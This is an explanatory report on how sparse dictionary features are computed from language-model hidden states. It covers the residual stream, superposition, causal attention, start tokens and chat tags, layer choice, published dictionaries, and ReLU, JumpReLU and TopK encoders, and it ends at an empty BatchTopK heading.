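# How text is linked to sparse dictionary features in language models

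## What it means to say that a feature fires on a text

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally, and some use sparse dictionary features to describe what a language model computes. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers. A second, simpler network learns a dictionary from those lists, which is a large set of patterns called features. Adding together a few of these patterns approximates any one list. When researchers say that a feature fires on a text, they mean roughly that its pattern appears in the numbers the model computes from that text.

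The best-known example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that the company described as firing on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages and ran each version halfway through the model. They decomposed the numbers the model had computed at that point using a dictionary of about 34 million features, then averaged each feature's values over the sentence. Feature number 31,164,353 had the highest average in every language they tested. That feature is specific to the layer and dictionary they used, and a different feature might have ranked highest if they had compared maximum values instead of averages.

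### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It looks up a vector for every token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out; GPT-3, for instance, has 96. A layer consists of two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a plain two-step network) then works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as a running sum. For token $t$ and layer $l$:

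$$x_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}_t^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_t^{(l)}$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The value of the stream at one token and one layer is a hidden state, a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

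The hidden state at "Bridge" can differ a great deal between "Golden Gate Bridge" and "Brooklyn Bridge" because attention has mixed in information from earlier positions. A text of $T$ tokens yields $T$ hidden states at each layer. The model produces no single vector for the whole text, so anyone who wants one number per text has to compute it from these states.

### Why researchers looked past single neurons

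The obvious unit to interpret is the neuron, one of the individual numbers inside an MLP block, but the residual stream has no equivalent. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so no individual coordinate of the stream has special status. MLP neurons do have special status, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis.

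Many MLP neurons appear to respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which is called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper also uses a small calculation to show why training can favour such neurons. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, A to D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

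Researchers now disagree about how jumbled neurons are. The standard example of a jumbled neuron used to be one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who had helped popularise that interpretation, argued that the neuron detects a V-shaped contour found in both images. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that in Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, close to 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) had one main function and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a rise from 1.7% of neurons interpreted in 2023 to about 70% of a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures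 are not comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the definition of a single meaning too loose, which seems the more serious complaint, since a broad enough description will cover almost anything.

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost entirely for the choice between singular and plural verbs on a standard test, and that the same number of sparse autoencoder features does no better. This is evidence that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but it does not establish whether each of those neurons has one meaning. The dispute concerns the reason for building dictionaries more than their use. The residual stream still has no neurons to read instead, and someone who read MLP neurons rather than dictionary features would still have to pick a layer and combine the values over tokens.

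### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

Dictionaries rest on two hypotheses. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its hidden states, and that a text involving several concepts produces a weighted sum of their directions. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) formalize the hypothesis in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* by writing a hidden state as approximately $\alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k$, where the $v$'s are the directions of the concepts present and the $\alpha$'s are non-negative amounts. They also assume sparsity, meaning that $k$ is far smaller than $d$.

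Under the superposition hypothesis, a model uses more such directions than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If most concepts are absent from most texts, a model can use these extra directions even though they overlap somewhat.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues) shows this in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

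Neighbouring directions in the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so if only one feature is present, at strength 1, projecting onto its neighbour gives $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ where the right answer is 0. A threshold can filter out this false reading, but it also shrinks the true values. If both neighbours of an absent feature are present, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and the threshold no longer suffices. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. Purely linear read-out from superposition also requires a large width, which according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) is nearly quadratic in the number of nonzero features if a single linear map must recover every combination of them.

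None of this proves that language models work the same way, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. Deng and colleagues found that sparse sums of directions fit data from the word embeddings of several small language models, and from all layers of four small BERT models, much better than they fit control data. The fit was sparsest in the first and last layers. This supports the assumptions, though only for models that are tiny by present standards.

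### The sparse autoencoder and where it came from

If hidden states are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of hidden states. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with two parts. The encoder takes the hidden state $x_t$ and computes $m$ coefficients, with $m$ usually far larger than $d$ and nearly all the coefficients zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

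$$x_t \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Here $f_{t,j}$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ at token $t$, $v_j$ is that feature's direction, and $b$ is a fixed offset. In the original design, training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients; later encoders enforce sparsity in other ways. The concepts are not specified in advance, and the features are named after training.

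Sparse coding researchers, including Olshausen and Field in 1997, worked on describing data as sums of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied the technique to the residual stream of a language model, and two papers in the autumn of 2023 established the version that uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In one of them, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To compare features with other candidate directions, they had a language model describe each one from sample texts and then predict its values on new texts from the description alone. SAE features scored higher on this test than single coordinates, random directions and standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage shrank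 with depth and had almost vanished by the final layer.

Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and closely studied one with 4,096 features. They used an SAE even though stronger algorithms for dictionary learning existed, because they worried that those algorithms might find structure that the model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder resembles one of the model's own MLP layers, so the model can plausibly extract whatever the SAE can.

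Templeton and colleagues tested whether these findings would hold in a large commercial model by training SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. They also checked whether the features merely duplicated neurons, and found that for 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, counters that 0.3 is far more than chance would produce, so the features may be more closely related to individual neurons than the 82% figure suggests.

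OpenAI did similar work on GPT-4 in the same year, and dictionaries for the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 followed, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). By 2026 Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, listed SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and many other models.

### The whole chain in notation

Write $s$ for the text, $w_1,\dots,w_T$ for its tokens, and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the hidden states at the chosen layer $l$ (dropping the superscript). Let $f_t$ be the sparse code of token $t$, the full list of its $m$ coefficients. Then

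$$s \to (w_1,\dots,w_T) \to (x_1,\dots,x_T) \to (f_1,\dots,f_T) \to (f_{1,j},\dots,f_{T,j}) \to a_j(s)$$

and every arrow involves a choice.

| Arrow leads to | What one has at this point | What someone had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1,\dots,w_T$ | $T$ tokens | the stretch of text and whatever surrounds it |
| $x_1,\dots,x_T$ | $d$ numbers per token | the model and the layer $l$ |
| $f_1,\dots,f_T$ | $m$ coefficients per token, mostly zero | the dictionary: its size, training data and type of encoder |
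| $f_{1,j},\dots,f_{T,j}$ | one number per token | the feature $j$ |
| $a_j(s)$ | one number | the pooling rule, such as the mean or the maximum |

For example, Pythia-70M represents a 20-token sentence as 20 hidden states of 512 numbers each. With a dictionary of 1,024 features, each hidden state becomes a list of 1,024 coefficients, one per feature. Choosing one feature leaves 20 values, one per token, which are then reduced to a single value for the sentence.

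Even the first arrow matters. Templeton and colleagues removed English parentheticals from their foreign-language sentences because an English "Golden Gate Bridge" in the Greek text would have spoiled the test. A feature's full name often shows the middle arrows. For example, one Neuronpedia page covers feature 8970 of a dictionary with about 65,000 entries and a BatchTopK encoder, for the residual stream at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B. The page also gives the feature's label, "clamping", which another language model wrote.

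A feature is an entry in the dictionary, with its encoder weights and its direction. The label is not part of it, and the feature exists whether or not anyone can say what it responds to. A concept is a property of text that a person can describe, such as mentioning a particular bridge. The literature blurs features and concepts, partly because "feature" was first used for the thing represented. Elhage, Hume and colleagues used the word that way, considered three definitions, and did not firmly commit to any. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A label can also match its feature only loosely. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's own automated rating classed the median text on which the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active at all as "irrelevant"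 to the bridge.

The coefficient $f_{t,j}$ is a feature's value at one token, while the feature activation $a_j(s)$ is its value for a text or span after pooling. Papers often call both "activation", and Templeton and colleagues use "feature activation" for a per-token value, the coefficient multiplied by the length of the feature's direction vector. "Fires" is even less precise. It can mean that $f_{t,j}$ is above zero for at least one token in the text, that $a_j(s)$ passes some threshold, or, as in the Wikipedia test, that $a_j(s)$ is the largest of any feature in the dictionary.

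## From text to hidden states at a chosen layer

The first two steps of the chain turn a text into tokens and the tokens into hidden states. The dictionary decomposes only these hidden states, so any choice made along the way, even whether to put a special token before the text, can affect every feature value.

### From words to tokens

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, and it often splits a word into several. Researchers who want one value per word then need a rule for handling words with several tokens. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) compared features in Llama-3-8B with a corpus in which every word has a grammatical tag. They matched tokens to words by character position and kept only the first token of each word, reasoning that the word's identity first becomes available there and that averaging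 over its tokens might dilute the signal.

At the first piece, though, the model has not yet processed the rest of the word. If a tokenizer splits both "unfold" and "unkind" after "un", the hidden state at "un" is the same for both words whenever the same text comes before them.

### Causal attention

The reason is that attention in these models moves information forwards only. An attention block contains several heads, and each head's output at position $t$ is a weighted average over positions:

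$$\text{head}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,i}\, V x_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,i} = 1$$

Here $V$ is a learned matrix, and the weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ sets how much position $t$ takes from position $i$. The sum stops at $t$. This restriction is called causal attention, and without it a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it. The MLP block works on each position separately, so it cannot bring in later tokens either. At every layer, then, $x_t$ depends on $w_1, \dots, w_t$ and on nothing after them. (BERT and similar models attend in both directions, so none of this applies to them.)

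The sentences "The bank was steep and muddy" and "The bank was closed on Sunday" have the same hidden states at "The", "bank" and "was", so any dictionary computes the same coefficients for those words in both. No feature can distinguish the two meanings of "bank" until the fourth word. In "They walked along the river until the bank gave way", the state at "bank" can already reflect the river, but how much features use such context is an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

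Removing the end of a text doesn't change the values at the remaining tokens, but removing the beginning can change all of them. Splitting a long document into chunks can therefore change the values in every chunk after the first, because each loses the text before it. Evidence that appears late in a text affects only the values from that point on. For example, if the last line of a text reveals that it is a joke, the values before that line are the same as in a serious text that is identical up to there.

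The first token has the least context, since its hidden state can reflect only that token. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage's hidden states to one vector, and using only the first token's state ranked in the bottom group for all three models.

Context length also limits how much earlier text a token can draw on. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's 2024 paper on dictionaries for GPT-4, used contexts of only 64 tokens in all its experiments. According to *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide for the widely used open-source library SAELens, which trains and runs SAEs, longer contexts give better dictionaries but slow down training. The guide's sample run uses 256 tokens. The examples used to interpret a feature can be shorter than its training contexts. For one Gemma 2 dictionary, Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 tokens but draws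 its examples from prompts of 128. A feature that responds only after several hundred tokens would have no examples there.

### The start token

Many developers put a special start token in front of every text. By the rule above, its hidden state at a given layer is the same vector for every text, because no tokens come before it and later tokens can't affect it. This vector is also very unusual.

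*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map. That map pushes the first position towards a direction that the MLP blocks then amplify strongly. In nearly all the models the paper tested, the first position developed massive activations (a few entries far larger than the rest) whatever token was there. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found that in a robot-control model that takes in images and text, one entry of the start token's hidden state was between 1,049 and 3,784 times the median entry.

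The same position is usually an attention sink, meaning that later tokens put much of their attention weight on it but take little information from it. In one layer of the robot-control model, the start token received 78% of the attention weight on average, but the vector it passed on was less than an eighth as long as the median for text tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks let a model avoid mixing information between tokens too much. Sinks are also hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token still acted as a sink in several heads after a separate, learnable sink was added to the model.

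Models differ in what happens without a start token:

| Model | Massive activations without a start token | With one in front |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | none | present |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B | present but much weaker | present |
| Mistral-7B | at the first full stop | at the start token |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | present | in the same places |
| Mixtral-8x7B | present | some move to the start token |

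The Gemma results come from *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), which also found that every Gemma model predicted text worse without the start token. The Mistral result is from *House of Cards* (2024), and the last two rows are from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Training explains some of the variation. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, a model always trained with the start token loses its sink when the token is missing, while a model trained without it forms a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first.

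"Leaving out the start token" can mean removing it from the model's input or only dropping its value from the results. Removing it from the input can change the hidden states of all the other tokens, so a dictionary trained with the token in place would receive vectors unlike those it was trained on. It is safer to keep the token in the input if the dictionary's training text had it, and to drop its value before pooling.

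The reason to drop it is clearest for a maximum. A coefficient starts out as a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state, so an entry a thousand times larger than normal can produce a large coefficient even where the feature's weight on it is small. Let $c$ be the value of feature $j$ at the start token. Since $c$ is the same for every text,

$$a_j(s) = \max\Big(c,\ \max_{t \ge 2} f_{t,j}\Big) \ge c$$

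Suppose a feature reaches 12 on texts about dogs and stays at 0 on other texts. If $c = 8$, the scores become 12 and 8, so no text scores zero, but the feature still separates the two groups. If $c = 40$, every text scores 40 and the feature no longer separates them. Its AUROC (the chance that a random text about dogs scores above a random other text, counting ties as half) is then 0.5. If the score is a mean instead, the start token adds $c/T$ to it. For $c = 40$, this adds 2 in a text of 20 tokens but only 0.1 in a text of 400, so short texts appear to contain more of the concept.

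Current tools handle start tokens inconsistently. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), who describe Google's dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, exclude start, end and padding tokens when they calculate how often features fire. Several features on Neuronpedia have labels that describe only the start token, so at least some of its feature pages include that token. One is feature 180 of a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B. Neuronpedia gives its density, the share of tokens on which it fires, as 2.7%, with prompts of 256 tokens. A feature that fired only on the start token would have a density of one in 256, or about 0.4%. If the density comes from those prompts, the feature also fires on quite a few ordinary tokens that its label doesn't mention.

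The sample code in the SAELens guide puts a start token at the beginning of each batch and an end token between documents. Some documents therefore begin partway through a context, after an unrelated document. The guide does not discuss whether to drop the start token's value, so the user must decide.

### Chat tags

Chat models use further special tokens, or fixed strings such as "Human:" and "Assistant:", to mark whose turn it is. An opening tag can alter every hidden state in the message because it comes before the whole message. A closing tag doesn't change those states, but it becomes the last token, so a method that reads only the last token's state will read the tag's instead of one from the message itself.

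Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic encountered this in 2024 while building classifiers for prompts about biological weapons. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they found that the texts used to train the language model, the dictionary and the classifier must all agree on whether to use Human/Assistant tags. Adding the tags to the classifier's text, to match the other two, improved the feature-based classifier. Consistency also mattered for a classifier trained directly on hidden states. The team presented these results as preliminary, but they fit what we would expect from causal attention, and matching the tags takes no extra effort.

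For Gemma 3, Google has done part of the matching. McDougall and colleagues took each dictionary for a base model and trained it further on conversations. The prompts came from two public collections of user messages, and the replies came from the corresponding Gemma chat model. Someone studying a chat model can therefore use a dictionary trained partly on conversations.

### Where in the layer to read

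Activations can be read at several places within a layer, so "layer 20" does not fully specify which ones are meant. The common places are the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream before or after both blocks. SAELens and Neuronpedia call the two residual stream positions `resid_pre` and `resid_post`. Because the stream is a running sum, `resid_post` at one layer is the same as `resid_pre` at the next. Layer numbers usually start from zero, so a dictionary for `resid_pre` at layer 8 works on the stream after the first eight layers (0 to 7).

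The residual stream holds everything the model has accumulated at a position up to that layer, whereas the output of a block, such as an MLP, holds only what that block adds. A feature for French text in the residual stream may therefore fire on every token of a French document, even if the model identified the language many layers earlier. The residual stream is the natural choice for detecting whether a text has some property, and most of the studies in this report use it.

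It is easy to apply a dictionary to hidden states from the wrong site because doing so raises no error. SAELens accepts any array with the right number of dimensions, and its documentation demonstrates this by encoding random numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, the hidden state has 2,304 entries at every layer, so a dictionary for layer 12 will process states from layer 20 and return plausible-looking coefficients. Agarwal used a Mistral dictionary for `resid_pre` alongside Llama and Gemma dictionaries for `resid_post`, and argued that one layer changes the stream little enough for a qualitative comparison. This mismatch may be acceptable for a rough comparison, but not for comparing exact values.

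McDougall and colleagues note that the size of these vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They rescaled the vectors during training and then built the correction into the finished dictionary, so users can feed in raw states. In its paper, OpenAI instead subtracted the mean of each vector's entries and scaled the vector to length 1 before encoding it. Anyone using a dictionary trained that way has to repeat those steps.

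### Which layer

OpenAI took hidden states from five sixths of the way through GPT-4, reasoning that a late layer should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. Templeton and colleagues took them from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither group based its choice on a published comparison of layers for detecting concepts in text.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, compared an early, a middle and a late layer in each of three Gemma 2 models: layers 5, 12 and 19 in the 2B model, and layers 9, 20 and 31 in the 9B model and its chat version. For each layer, they combined the features over all tokens and trained a simple classifier for tasks such as detecting toxic messages and attempts to jailbreak a model. The middle layers typically performed best, by a small margin.

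This evidence is modest because the tasks are all of one kind and three layers per model are too few to show where performance peaks. Each layer also has its own dictionary. Gallifant and colleagues chose dictionaries with a similar number of active features, but a middle layer might still perform best because its dictionary is better, even if its hidden states are no more informative.

Agarwal's benchmark avoids the last problem by testing hidden states directly, without a dictionary. It covers 17 concepts, from academic tone to negation, and three candidate layers in each of three models. The best layer on average was 16 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and 31, the last layer, in Llama-3.1-8B. So the advantage of middle layers does not hold across models, at least for hidden states.

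Agarwal also reports that results are stable across layers, with rank correlations between 0.961 and 0.990. These correlations are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because they cover every combination of concept and pooling rule, and the concepts differ greatly in difficulty. Six are nearly solved under every rule, while results for several others are close to chance. Easy concepts will rank above hard ones at any layer, which alone raises the correlation. When Agarwal measured agreement between layers for single concepts, two of the hard ones, contrast and causation, fell well below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability in Llama and Gemma.

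Late layers can also retain simple information. Bondielli and colleagues accurately recovered most parts of speech from features at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, near the end of the model, although earlier research had associated grammar with lower layers and meaning with higher ones. A middle layer is a sensible first guess, but anyone with labelled examples should try several layers.

### Which dictionaries exist

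Researchers often choose among the layers that already have a published dictionary. They can train a dictionary for a single layer on modest hardware, but most studies of text use published ones.

| Dictionaries | Model | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | all |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 9, 20, 31 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B, base | 10, 22, 34 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | all, with more sizes at four layers per model |
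| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 |
| Community release | OLMo 3 7B Think | 31 recommended |

The Gemma 2 rows follow AlphaNeural's *Gemma Scope*, a copy of Google's model card. The 9B chat model has dictionaries only at layers 9, 20 and 31, which helps explain the design of Gallifant and colleagues' experiment. For Gemma 3, Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features at every layer, but million-feature dictionaries at only four depths, which in the 12B model are layers 12, 24, 31 and 41.

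The choice is often narrower outside the Gemma family. Goodfire released dictionaries for two Llama models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and *olmo-3-7b-think-saes* on Hugging Face is a community release for a reasoning model. Hosted access can disappear even where the files remain. Goodfire has deprecated its SAE demo and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

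### Studying a model, or using one as a reader

People run text through a model and a dictionary for two purposes. The first is to learn what the model was computing on a particular occasion, for example when it gave a harmful answer. This requires reproducing the original input exactly, including the system prompt and the chat tags. With causal attention, later tokens cannot change earlier states, so running the same tokens through the model again after the conversation is finished gives the same states as when the model was writing, apart from rounding. If the system prompt is missing, the states are not those of the original conversation.

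Other researchers want to learn about the text itself, so it does not matter to them which model processes it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, call this model a reader. They used Llama 3.3 70B, taking its hidden states at layer 50, with texts of under 2,048 tokens. They compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other leading models to the same prompts, and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. A separate language model checked the answers to confirm the difference. One reader can process text from any source, including people and models whose internals are secret. But Llama's features cannot show how Grok-4 produced its answers.

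Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how the two kinds of question connect. In a sample of the data used to train the model Tulu-3, the reader's features showed that maths prompts tended to come with replies containing "I hope it is correct". This finding was only about the data, so they had to give Tulu-3 itself new prompts to find out whether it had learned the pattern, and they found that it had.

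A reader's dictionary also works better on some texts than on others. Jiang and colleagues' dictionary was trained on chat conversations. When they used its features to search for texts with a given property, the search worked better on chat replies, reasoning traces and the Pile, a broad collection of public text, than on biology abstracts or short stories. They attribute this to similarity with the training text, though the Pile is not obviously similar to chat. The feature labels may partly explain the difference, since writing new labels from chat and Pile examples improved results on similar data.

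Similarly, in Anthropic's classifier study, adding biology text to the dictionary's training data improved detection on every test set except the one written by people. But some mismatches do less harm than expected. In a preliminary test, Gallifant and colleagues applied Gemma dictionaries trained only on text to a related model that also processes images, and the features were still useful for classifying photographs of food and flowers.

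## From hidden states to sparse coefficients

The next step in the chain is the dictionary's encoder, which turns each hidden state into a sparse code.

### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

Most sparse autoencoders for language models share the same two equations:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x_t + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\, f_t + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows of $d$ numbers, one row per feature. The dot product of feature $j$'s row $w_j$ with the hidden state, plus the feature's bias, is its pre-activation:

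$$p_{t,j} = w_j \cdot x_t + b_{\text{enc},j}$$

For hidden states of a given length, it is largest when the hidden state points in the same direction as the row. The activation function $\sigma$ then turns the $m$ pre-activations into coefficients and sets most of them to zero. (Some papers subtract the decoder's offset from $x_t$ before encoding, which has the same effect as a different bias.)

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $v_j$, so each feature has two vectors. Its row $w_j$ determines the size of the coefficient, and its direction $v_j$ determines what the coefficient adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* starts training with the two vectors equal, but they can become different as training proceeds.

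In the original design, training reduces this loss, averaged over many hidden states:

$$L = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} f_{t,j}\, \lVert v_j \rVert$$

The second term is the L1 penalty on the size of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Templeton and colleagues included the length $\lVert v_j \rVert$ because without it, training could halve the penalty by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Other groups instead fix every direction at length 1. When the lengths vary, the size of a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by $\lVert v_j \rVert$, so the raw coefficient alone is a poor measure of it.

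For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained a dictionary on Qwen3.5-9B with $d = 4{,}096$ and $m = 65{,}536$. On average, 128 coefficients per token were nonzero, or one in 512.

### ReLU and a worked example

The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a made-up dictionary with $d = 2$ and $m = 3$, encoder rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and all biases equal to $-0.5$. For feature 3 at token 1, the dot product is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0 = 1.2$, and adding the bias gives 0.7. Four tokens give these codes:

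| Token | Hidden state | Pre-activations | ReLU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.5, 0.7) | (1.5, 0, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0, 0.4) | (−0.5, −0.1, −0.18) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.9, 1.2) | (0.4, 0.7, 1.0) | (0.4, 0.7, 1.0) |
| 4 | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, −0.3, 0.26) | (0.5, 0, 0.26) |

Reading down the third entries of the codes gives feature 3's values over the text, 0.7, 0, 1.0 and 0.26, ready for pooling.

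Under ReLU, a feature's value depends only on the hidden state and that feature's own row and bias, so deleting other features would not change it. The drawback is that overlapping features fire together. Token 1's hidden state lies exactly along feature 1's row, but feature 3 also fires because the two rows have a dot product of 0.6.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes coefficients systematically too small. Suppose that a hidden state is exactly $a$ times a single direction of length 1, and that only this feature is active, with coefficient $f$. The loss is then

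$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and its minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, below the true amount. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a true amount of 1.5 becomes 1.2, a loss of 20%, while a true amount of 0.5 becomes 0.2, a loss of 60%. Amounts below 0.3 become zero. This bias is called shrinkage.

In this simple case, shrinkage preserves the order of one feature's values, except that the weakest all become zero. It also changes the ratio between a strong coefficient and a weak one, so comparing their sizes is riskier.

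*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) addresses the L1 penalty's bias toward small coefficients by giving the encoder two paths. One path determines whether a feature is on, and the other sets the size of its coefficient. Shu and colleagues explain that the L1 penalty then applies only to the first path, so it no longer shrinks active coefficients.

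### JumpReLU

JumpReLU separates the two decisions with a simpler device, a learned threshold $\theta_j$ for each feature:

$$f_{t,j} = \begin{cases} p_{t,j} & \text{if } p_{t,j} > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose feature 3's value of 0.26 at token 4 is noise. A ReLU encoder can remove it only by lowering the feature's bias by at least 0.26, which also lowers the value at token 1 from 0.7 to at most 0.44 and the value at token 3 from 1.0 to at most 0.74. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5 removes the weak value and leaves the other two unchanged.

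Each feature's value still depends only on its own weights and the hidden state. But the coefficient now jumps from zero to $\theta_j$, so a small change in the hidden state can switch a feature on at a sizeable value. This matters for much of the published work on text because Google's widely used Gemma Scope dictionaries have JumpReLU encoders.

### TopK

A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features directly, so the training loss needs no L1 penalty, and the shrinkage that the penalty causes disappears.

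With $k = 1$, the example codes become $(1.5, 0, 0)$, $(0, 0, 0)$, $(0, 0, 1.0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 0)$. Feature 3 is now zero at tokens 1 and 4, although its weights and the hidden states have not changed. At token 1, its pre-activation was 0.7 and feature 1's was 1.5, so TopK kept only feature 1. TopK would have kept the same 0.7 at a token where the other two pre-activations were lower. A zero under TopK can therefore mean that other features were stronger, so a concept may not register in a dense passage with many other concepts, even if it would in a plainer one.

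The reverse can also happen. The encoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has no separate encoder bias, so it keeps $k$ features even at a token where every match is poor. Without the biases of $-0.5$, token 2 would keep feature 2 at 0.4. (Token 2 has no active feature above because its largest pre-activation is negative. OpenAI's code also applies a ReLU, which rarely matters in practice because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive.)

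OpenAI's evidence suggests that TopK removes more noise than signal. The team described features of GPT-2 small by the short token patterns that activate them. At similar sparsity, these patterns accounted for more than 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK features as for ReLU features, with only slightly lower precision. However, the test favours features that respond to fixed wording and is less informative about features for abstract properties of a text.

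### BatchTopK

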